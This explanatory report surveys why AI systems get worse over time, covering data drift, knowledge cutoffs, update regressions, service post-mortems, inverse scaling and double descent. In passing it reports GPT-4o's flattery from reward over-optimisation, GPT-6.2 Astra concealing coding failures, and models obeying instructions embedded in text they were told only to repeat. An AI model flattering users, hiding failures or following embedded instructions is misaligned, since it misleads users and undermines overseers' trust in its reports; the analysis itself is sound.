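The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to score more than 5 million patients a year for their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the version fitted to 2016 data, with its coefficients unchanged, to patients from 2016 to 2020. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. Performance had not changed significantly before the COVID-19 pandemic.

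The published figures allow a closer look at the cause. In both years, the top 10% included about 48% of the patients who went into hospital or died. But these patients fell from 3.8% to 3.0% of the total, so the share of correct alarms had to fall:

- 2016: 0.48 × 3.8% / 10% ≈ 18%
- 2020: 0.48 × 3.0% / 10% ≈ 14%

The algorithm was about as good as before at identifying at-risk patients, but there were fewer of them. Its average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, so its predictions did not reflect the drop.

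Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They trained a model on emergency patients at an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on patients from the next six years. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gave an admitted patient a higher score than one who was not admitted. It averaged 0.875 in the later years, slightly better than the 0.860 in training. But the model's forecast of the number of beds needed each day, which had been almost exact in training, was off by 7.4 beds on average. This can happen because the AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, while the bed forecast depends on the probabilities it assigns them. If a model rates each of 200 patients 3 percentage points too low, their order is unchanged but the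 forecast is six beds short.

### Language models after their training data end

A language model's training data stop at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 on events up to late 2024. On later events its score fell sharply, and the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. The score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 0.72 to 0.19 for events after September 2023, but it declined only 32% of those questions and usually guessed wrong on the rest.

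The decline can be gradual. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about medical guidelines that had changed. Accuracy was lower for newer guidelines but did not drop sharply at the cutoff. They suggest that training data contain less text about recent guidelines than about older ones.

Questions about new events are a covariate shift, since the model can still answer the old questions as well as before. A changed rule is concept drift, because the correct answer to an old question changes. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies, so an answer learned before then became wrong. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules. All 12 models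 tested were nearly perfect on medical advice that had changed long ago. On recent changes, GPT-4o scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, though the recent questions may also have been harder.

Current models do worse on newer puzzles, even though puzzles seldom depend on the news. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), all nine models scored lower on puzzles posted after the cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier. The difference was 6 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 for Grok 4.7. Because there were only 56 recent puzzles, only the three largest differences were clearly more than chance. The recent puzzles may be harder, or the old ones may have been in the models' training data.

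*Test of Time* (2025) provides some evidence that recognising old text can raise a model's score. On fill-in-the-blank questions from scientific papers, most models did worse on papers published after their training cutoff than on earlier ones. When a language model wrote new questions from the same kind of papers, other models did equally well on both. If familiar wording inflates the scores on older papers, those scores overestimate the models' ability, and part of the drop after the cutoff corrects for that.

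### Has the system got worse, or only its fit to the world?

One view is that an unchanged model has not regressed, and only its fit to the world has got worse. The model still gets the same score on a fixed test. Grok-4 can still answer questions about 2023, and the veterans' algorithm still finds about 48% of the patients at risk. If hospital use returned to its 2016 pattern, the extra false alarms would disappear without any change to the algorithm.

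But people use these systems for jobs in the present. Google Flu Trends was meant to estimate current flu levels, and at times its estimates were much worse than before. A model that would still be right about 2017 doesn't help a hospital manager who is seven beds short today. The different rates of ageing that Vela and colleagues found also suggest that durability depends partly on the model, not only on how the world changes.

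Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for the no-regression argument. Keeping a model's file guarantees only the old score on the old test. Later AI need not be worse than earlier AI, because developers can train new models for the new conditions, but someone has to keep doing so just to maintain the same performance.

### Repairs and their side effects

Retraining is the obvious remedy. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, retraining every six months cut the average bed error from 7.4 to 4.0, and retraining every three months did no better. The error still grew over the years, perhaps because each round used all the earlier data, so recent changes carried little weight. But training only on recent data can also increase error. In Vela and colleagues' weather test, a neural network trained on three months of data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year,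 which covered every season.

Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, and even a different random starting point can change the result. Vela and colleagues report that healthcare and other high-risk industries have tended to avoid automatic retraining for such reasons. Recalibration is a milder repair that adjusts a model's probabilities but not its weights. It could correct a forecast of hospital beds, but it would not improve the veterans' algorithm's selection of patients, because the usual methods keep patients in the same order and the same 10% would rank highest.

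Language models can get newer information through retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and supplies them with the question. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tested this on questions about the news from 2020 to 2024. Recent articles helped, but accuracy still declined for later events. For most models, it declined somewhat even when they received the article that contained the answer. In Guan and colleagues' medical test, the effect of search tools ranged from a 3% loss to a 14% gain.

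Retrieved documents may also be out of date. Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed a current document in 97–100% of trials, but often followed an obsolete one too. When the prompt didn't tell models to trust the document, an obsolete one overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. Giving models the current date made little difference. The largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases when the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, but this works only if someone has recorded that date.

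Monitoring can reveal when a model needs repair. Checking whether the inputs have changed is quick, but it can miss concept drift, in which the right answers change. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) reports that concept drift and a model's errors are only loosely related, and that the relationship depends heavily on the kind of model. Checking predictions against outcomes is more direct, but for the veterans' algorithm it means waiting 90 days. US and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify a method, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Whether anyone notices a problem can depend on the measure used. The veterans' algorithm's overall accuracy stayed stable while its false alarms increased, and the Australian model's AUROC held up while its bed forecasts went wrong.

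## When a new version or a running service does worse

Developers usually replace ageing models, but a new version with a higher average score can fail at things its predecessor did well. A running service can also get worse between versions without its owner noticing for weeks. Premise 2 of the no-regression argument, that developers test each new version and release only the better ones, therefore doesn't rule out either problem.

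### The arithmetic of an update

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 840, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. The new version corrects 100 of the old one's mistakes, but it also gets 60 of the 800 questions (7.5%) wrong that the old one had answered correctly.

Researchers call the 60 new failures negative flips and the 100 corrections positive flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures the damage with the negative flip rate:

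NFR = negative flips / all questions = 60 / 1,000 = 6%

The negative flip rate can't exceed the new model's error rate, so a very accurate model will have a low negative flip rate even if all its mistakes are new. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides it by that error rate. In the example, this gives 6% / 16% = 37.5%, so more than a third of the new version's mistakes would not have happened without the update.

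The same rise in accuracy can come with more than twice as many negative flips. If the two versions' mistakes were independent, the new version would fail on 16% of the 800 questions that the old one got right, which is 128, and succeed on 84% of the other 200, which is 168. Accuracy would again go from 80% to 84%.

One cause of negative flips is a small gap between the scores of the right answer and the next-highest one. If an image classifier gives "husky" a score of 0.52 and "wolf" 0.48, a slight shift during retraining is enough to reverse their order. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories. They can also affect answers the old model gave with high confidence, for example if it had relied on a misleading cue.

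Developers can reduce the number of negative flips. The simplest way to use new data is to go back to the pretrained model and fine-tune it on the old and new data together, but *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that this causes many negative flips. It proposes mixing the weights of the old and new models to keep the new model's accuracy while preserving more of the old model's correct answers. If a weight is 1.0 in one model and 2.0 in the other, an even mixture sets it to 1.5. Most of this research concerns models that label images or text, where it is easy to check whether an answer changed from right to wrong. Checking is harder with a chatbot, which can word a correct answer in many ways.

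### Telling a change from noise

A developer who sees a score rise or fall needs to know whether chance could explain it. When both versions have answered the same questions, the usual tool is McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. The questions fall into the four groups that *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) also uses:

- both versions right: 740
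- both versions wrong: 100
- only the new version right: 100
- only the old version right: 60

The test ignores the first 840 questions, because they don't help to decide which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 160 would be like a coin toss, and about 80 would go each way. The test statistic is

(100 − 60)² / (100 + 60) = 10

Chance would produce a value of 10 or more about once in 600 tests, so the improvement is almost certainly real. With 168 positive and 128 negative flips, the net gain is still 40, but the statistic falls to 5.4. Chance would produce a value that high about once in 50 tests.

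A low probability in McNemar's test means that average performance changed, but the 60 failures will not necessarily all recur, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. At the rates Chen and colleagues found for unchanged models, between 28 and 70 answers in 1,000 would differ without an update. A careful tester therefore also runs the old version twice to see how many answers flip when nothing has changed.

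### The dispute over GPT-4

The 2023 argument about whether GPT-4 had lost ability or only changed its behavior was harder to settle than it first seemed. Narayanan and Kapoor had blamed the apparent decline on a test that contained only primes. But the revised version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called almost every number composite, so its accuracy was about what random guessing would give.

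The choice of composites may explain much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used composites with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have one. The March version could often find a small factor. For instance, it rejected 16,450 as a prime because the number is even. It therefore had some skill at the task that Narayanan and Kapoor's harder numbers did not reveal.

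It is less clear whether the June version had lost that skill. The prompt told both versions to think step by step, but the June version didn't follow the instruction. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June. The instruction had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it raised the June version's very little. On a second task, which involved repeatedly squaring and adding digits, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% as its answers shrank from more than 2,000 characters to ten. GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks over the same months.

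These results could reflect a change in behaviour alone, since the June version may still have been able to do the working but stopped writing it out. In a summary that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence of lost ability and held that the model would show the same ability if prompted slightly differently. A prompt that restored the March score on the same 1,000 numbers would be strong evidence for their view.

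Programs that kept sending the original prompt got worse answers in either case. On the digit task, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between the two versions, far more than random variation would explain. OpenAI had not documented what it changed. Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the most important problem, because nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes every few months without explanation.

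### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI later explained that the update had combined several changes to training, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This looks like reward over-optimisation.

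The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, with good benchmark results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable results. This is the clearest counterexample to premise 2, because the company compared the versions and chose the worse one. OpenAI had kept a copy of the old version, so it was able to reverse the mistake quickly.

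### Faults in running services

A service can also get worse while its models stay the same. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout is not going smoothly* reported that when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users found it failing at simple problems that earlier OpenAI models had solved. ChatGPT now used a router to send each question to one of four versions of GPT-5, with or without extended reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Altman's explanation that this "autoswitcher" had been down for much of a day, "and the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber".

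Claude had a longer period of problems that summer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces complaints about the model to three separate bugs in the software that runs it.

Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers intended for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic shared work among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a rare fault can reach many users, because each user may send many requests. If 1% of requests go wrong independently, someone who sends 35 has about a 30% chance of at least one failure. The failures here also clustered, because a user's later messages tended to go to the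 same server as earlier ones.

The second bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third arose in the step that picks the next token. Claude calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but some operations converted them to a more precise 32-bit format. The 16-bit format rounds 0.3000 and 0.3005 to the same value, for example, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Different parts of the program could end up with different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the best token was dropped altogether. Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens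 sometimes returned completely wrong results. The engineers replaced it with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's tests had not revealed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. The company reversed or fixed the faulty changes and promised to test the live service continuously. It also wrote that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders cannot check that statement, though the technical detail makes an accident believable.

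OpenAI investigated its programming tool, Codex, after users had complained of a decline since September 2025, but found no comparable cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team moved all of OpenAI's staff to the public version, traced complaints to particular machines and tested each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, so the team removed them. A bug that could make an answer switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

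Part of the decline came from how people used Codex. When a conversation grows too long, the program replaces it with a summary. Performance dropped with each summary, and a growing share of sessions used them. Users were also connecting more external tools, although Codex did better with simple setups in the team's tests. Like the ageing models in the previous section, Codex was receiving harder inputs than before.

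### Post-mortems from 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the product:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.
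- On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it at every turn, so Claude kept working while forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop on one of them.

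Willison (2026) noted that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not to blame. Anthropic insists that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it deliberately chose the lower default even though its own tests had shown slightly worse results at that setting. It judged the extra speed worth it, and many users disagreed. A developer that releases only what it considers better can still leave customers worse off, because its judgment also takes speed and cost into account.

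The other two faults got past extensive checks. The deletion bug went unnoticed through reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change hid it in most of the staff's sessions. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, so newer models may make such mistakes easier to catch.

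Small declines such as the one caused by the word limit are hard to detect without a large test. Suppose a change breaks 5% of answers and repairs 2%. A test of 100 questions would typically show five broken and two repaired, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. A test of 1,000 questions would typically show 50 and 20, and chance alone would produce one this uneven less than once in 1,000 tests.

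Companies differ in how much they disclose. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that in May 2026 the head of Codex announced on X that his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance from GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not say what the issues were and published no post-mortem. Nearly all the declines that companies have explained lasted days or weeks, and most ended when the company undid a change. These cases suggest that testing does not reliably keep worse versions from the public, but they are consistent with the idea that a company can go back to an earlier version.

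### Weak points in new models

A new model can also be worse in one respect by design or by accident of training, which a bug fix won't change. Developers report such weaknesses in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers health advice, invented facts, deception about code and attempts to get round the model's safeguards, among many other topics. With so many tests, some scores will fall by chance. If an unchanged model took 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. A drop in score is more convincing evidence of a real decline if it is large or appears again in a fresh test.

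When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model concealed failures in its coding work twice as often as an unnamed comparison model, according to *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026). Owen relies on a report by The New Stack and notes that the report's headline does not name the model used for comparison. The figure therefore can't establish a decline from GPT-6 Astra, but it suggests that users should check the model's work before accepting it.

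The programmer Armin Ronacher let Astra manage a large software project almost by itself. After 35 hours and around 4 billion tokens, it had delivered nothing he considered valuable. He later saw the same behaviour in ordinary programming with Astra, but had not seen it in earlier OpenAI models. This is one person's experience, and no paired test supports it. A model could do better than its predecessor on standard coding tests and still disappoint on a project like this.

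### Complaints with no settled cause

GPT-6 Astra drew complaints within days of its release in September 2026, and OpenAI confirmed some of them. 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists three faults that the Codex team had corrected by 12 September. Some "skills", or saved instructions for particular tasks, dated from earlier models and either activated too often or kept Astra from checking its own work. An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make Astra stop early or answer old messages, and affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. Some badly configured servers also measurably reduced quality for a small part of the traffic.

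Complaints continued after those repairs. Three days later, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reported that Chinese-speaking users seemed to be the worst affected and that many believed OpenAI was sending their questions to weaker models. The outlet blamed a shortage of computing capacity but offered no confirmation from OpenAI. A software update that day had only partly helped.

Some users tried to identify the model themselves with a web page that sets three random challenges and compares the answers with those typical of known GPT models. The comparison is possible because a model asked for random numbers tends to give some more often than others. Changes to a model's instructions or reasoning settings could presumably alter this pattern too, so an unexpected result does not prove that the model was replaced.

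Google's Gemini faced similar criticism that autumn. In a poll by the technology site Android Authority, more than 1,200 people answered the question "Do you feel that Google Gemini has gotten worse in recent months?" Walker (2026) reports in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* that over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% did not use it.

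If the voters had been a random sample of Gemini's users, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But they chose to take part, and unhappy users had more reason to do so. Suppose only 25% of users thought Gemini had got worse, but they were five times as likely to vote as everyone else. They would cast 62.5% of the votes:

(0.25 × 5) / (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.625

The poll's presentation may have tilted the result further. *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026), the article that carried the poll, quoted several complaints from Reddit and called Gemini "horrendous" as a voice assistant. Voters could say that Gemini had got worse or that it had not, but they had no separate option for saying it had improved. "Gemini" could also mean any of several models, or the assistant on a phone. Google had just put new limits on its free and cheapest plans, so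 some voters may have been describing a smaller allowance and others a less capable model.

Such a poll shows that hundreds of people were dissatisfied, which is a good reason to investigate, but not how common the problem was or what caused it.

Many users suspect that companies save money by running models at lower precision. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights this way can change the model's answers. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a company had done this, because the model would keep its name and might be only slightly worse. In the explanations above, no developer mentions such a decision. Anthropic's precision bug affected how the model chose tokens, not how its weights were stored.

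The evidence for routing is stronger, since GPT-5's switch did fail. If a service sends some questions to a weaker model, someone who asks the same question many times should get a mixture of good and bad answers. Changed instructions produce a different pattern. In the Claude Code case, programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, the company's interface for other software, were unaffected, so comparing Claude Code with the API would have pointed to the product as the source of the problem.

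It may also be that only people's expectations have changed. When users complained about GPT-4 in 2023, Willison thought it more likely that they were noticing its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. People may also give a tool harder jobs once they trust it. To test this explanation, a user can save a set of prompts and answers in the first week and repeat the prompts later. If the new answers are as good as the old ones, the service probably hasn't declined at those tasks. Few people keep such a set, so most complaints are impossible to check afterwards.

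### When a company retires a model

A negative flip does little harm while the old version is still available, because people who depend on the affected ability can switch back. Once the company retires the old version, they lose that ability unless a later model restores it.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but about a day later Altman promised to bring it back for some users, VentureBeat reported. When OpenAI later retired the model, 0.1% of users still chose it, which would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

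The same thing happens when a company replaces one kind of product with another. Google has been replacing its older voice assistant, Google Assistant, with Gemini. In a second poll in Walker's October article, 46% of 909 voters called this a downgrade and wanted Assistant back, while 10% called it an improvement. Another 19% said that Gemini was fine for AI tasks but struggled with basic commands. These voters also chose to take part, but it is plausible that a system that can write essays is worse than a simpler one at basic commands. Walker, who uses Gemini in the car, finds that it goes off topic when asked for directions and tries to play music through apps that aren't installed.

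People who move to a replacement model often have to rewrite their prompts and recheck their programs, even if the new model is better overall. Once a company withdraws the old model, outside researchers can no longer put new questions to it, so any later comparison has to rely on saved answers. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI was offering dated copies of both.

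## When larger models or longer reasoning give worse answers

Premise 3 of the no-regression argument is that chips, money, methods and data keep growing. This supports the conclusion only if adding these resources never makes a model worse, but on some tasks it does. A larger model with more training can score lower than a smaller one, and a model can score lower when it reasons for longer.

### Inverse scaling

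As developers add training compute, pretraining loss falls predictably and most skills improve. In inverse scaling, performance on a task gets worse as the loss falls. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest they ran to find such tasks. Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions and the GPT-3 models' results on them. The organisers then tested the questions on models from several companies, with training compute from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, including private models that entrants could not tailor their questions to. People also answered a sample of the questions, because a wrong answer key would also produce inverse scaling. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize. None won a higher prize, largely because no task clearly showed serious consequences outside the test.

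In a winning task called Memo Trap, the model must complete a quote so that it ends in the word "heavy". The quote opens with "Absence makes the heart grow", and the model chooses between "heavy" and "fonder". Larger models have memorized the proverb better and chose "fonder" more often. GPT-4 did worse on this task than every GPT-3 model.

Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was a good decision. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins. The bet's expected value is

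0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

so the decision was bad despite the win. The prompt first gives ten correctly answered examples, but in all of them the good bets win and the bad bets lose. Small models scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give. From around 10^22 FLOP, many models scored below 50%, apparently because they had picked up the misleading pattern that winners decide well. They had not lost a skill that the small models possessed, but their answers were worse.

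McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes. Memorised text can override the prompt, as in Memo Trap, and correct examples can mislead, as in Hindsight Neglect. A model may also solve an easier task that resembles the real one. When asked to complete "A beagle is not a type of", larger models tended to choose "dog" over "pigeon", as if the "not" were missing. Finally, models may imitate human mistakes in their training data. The evidence was a logic task on which small models scored near 100% and most large ones near 0%. But the right answer was always "yes", so a small model could get full marks without using logic.

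Some of these trends reversed in a larger model. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest results. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell with size and then rose. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and performance on one improved throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the easier one, medium-sized models do the easier one and get the answer wrong, and large models recognise the real task. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the four inverse trends U-shaped or flat.

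Even when performance follows a U-shaped curve, the largest model can do worse than a smaller one. On Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model did slightly better than the next largest but still worse than the smallest. Performance can also rise with scale and then fall. In one task, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. They improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, then got worse as they became more likely to follow those instructions.

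### Inverse scaling in 2026

Recent models still have such weaknesses. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the rising phase of simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers and asked for a range of forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. In each simulation, an intervention later brought infections down. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between ECI and forecast quality was −0.62, where −1 would mean that forecasts always got worse as ECI rose. The more capable models had detected the exponential growth and projected it further, so their highest forecasts were much too high once the growth stopped. When the numbers grew in a straight line before the drop, the correlation was +0.61. For real US measles data, it was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead.

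Information about what the numbers represented did not always help. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation, it wrote that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but its central forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. On forecasts about a simulated strategy game, the long-range correlation was −0.42 when Merrill and colleagues scored the whole range of each forecast, but +0.45 when they scored yes-or-no questions. If the true number turns out to be 400, forecasts of 2,000 and 2 million are equally wrong about whether it will exceed 1,000, but 2 million is a far worse estimate. More capable models can therefore look better on a yes-or-no benchmark and still be more dangerous to rely on when larger errors do more harm.

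Some problems in ordinary benchmarks also show inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. These made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. The researchers selected these problems because they showed the effect, so chance probably accounts for some of them and exaggerates the gap.

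*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a larger open model did worse than a smaller one on some kind of question about images. When both models reasoned step by step, the typical gap disappeared. The larger model did better in 101 cases but still did clearly worse in 96. Some of this improvement might have appeared in any retest, because cases chosen for a large gap tend to show a smaller one the next time.

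### Wrong answers in place of no answer

A model that starts answering questions it used to avoid can give more correct answers and also more wrong ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Larger models and those with more post-training gave more correct answers and avoided fewer questions, but models with post-training also gave more wrong answers than those without it.

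Suppose an early model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and avoids 50, while its successor gets 60 right and 35 wrong and avoids only five. Accuracy has doubled, but the user now has 35 errors to catch instead of 20. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts c, the early model scores 30 − 20c and its successor 60 − 35c. The early model is the better choice if an error does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good (c > 2).

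Zhou and colleagues found that people often overlooked errors on difficult questions. Users could not rely on the models for easy questions either. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

The avoidance category includes rambling text that happened not to answer the question, so the early models were not necessarily being cautious. Newer models do not always guess, either. Grok-4 declined most questions about events after its training data ended. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues list dozens of similar failures in later models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes do not show how common the problem was.

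### Double descent

Adding weights, data or training time can also increase a model's error before reducing it again, a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new examples first falls, then rises to a peak near the point where the model has just enough capacity to fit its training data perfectly, then falls again. A model with just enough capacity has very few settings of its weights that fit every example, including those with errors or random noise, and these settings tend to be extreme. A much larger model has many settings that fit, and training tends to find a less extreme one that works better on new examples.

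*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies the same effect in a model of fixed size that receives more data. Take a linear model with d weights, whose inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The squares of the true weights sum to 1, and the training answers contain noise with a variance of 0.1. If several settings fit the data, training picks the one with the smallest weights. With n training examples, the expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

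(1 − n/d) + 0.1 × n/(d − n − 1) if n is less than d − 1

0.1 × d/(n − d − 1) if n is more than d + 1

The term 1 − n/d is the error from what the model has not yet had enough data to learn. The terms with 0.1 are the error from fitting noise. With 100 weights, the error is:

- no examples: 1.00
- 50 examples: 0.60
- 90 examples: 1.10
- 110 examples: 1.11
- 200 examples: 0.10

Going from 50 to 90 examples makes this model worse than having no data at all, while 200 examples make it much better.

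The peak is highest when many training examples have wrong labels, according to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025). A standard demonstration, reproduced in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), deliberately mislabels 15% of the images and trains for up to 4,000 passes through the data. Double descent also occurs in models other than neural networks, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work about three decades older than the 2019 research that made it famous.

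Developers can usually avoid the peak by stopping training early, before the model fits the noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Double descent shows that more data or more weights can make a model worse, but it is unlikely to explain a chatbot's decline.

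### When longer reasoning hurts

Models generally score higher when they reason for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for exceptions with nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and open-weight developers. In one set of questions, the models read that someone has, for example, an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and had to say how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. When irrelevant computer code replaced the statements about probability, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.

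The models had different weaknesses. When a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, o3 tended to apply the puzzle's complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate, probably because they disguised the resemblance. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Showing the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. Longer reasoning did not make answers worse on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

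Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length either by setting a budget or by letting the model answer each question five times and comparing its shorter attempts with its longer ones. When they compared attempts, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the counting questions with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% as the reasoning got longer. *Inverse scaling in test time compute*, a LessWrong page about the study, includes the objection that getting stuck may cause both the long attempt and the wrong answer. R1's accuracy did not fall similarly when the researchers set the budget, which supports the objection. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell under both methods, so the extra reasoning probably caused errors for that model.

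Models can also reach a right answer and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made models, mostly small open ones that handle images, answer after every step of their reasoning. Stopping each model at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by up to 21%. Doing this requires knowing the answers, and some of the early correct answers may have been lucky. A model guessing at random among four options after each of five steps would be right at least once 76% of the time. But abandoned right answers were more common on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), so luck is unlikely to explain them all.

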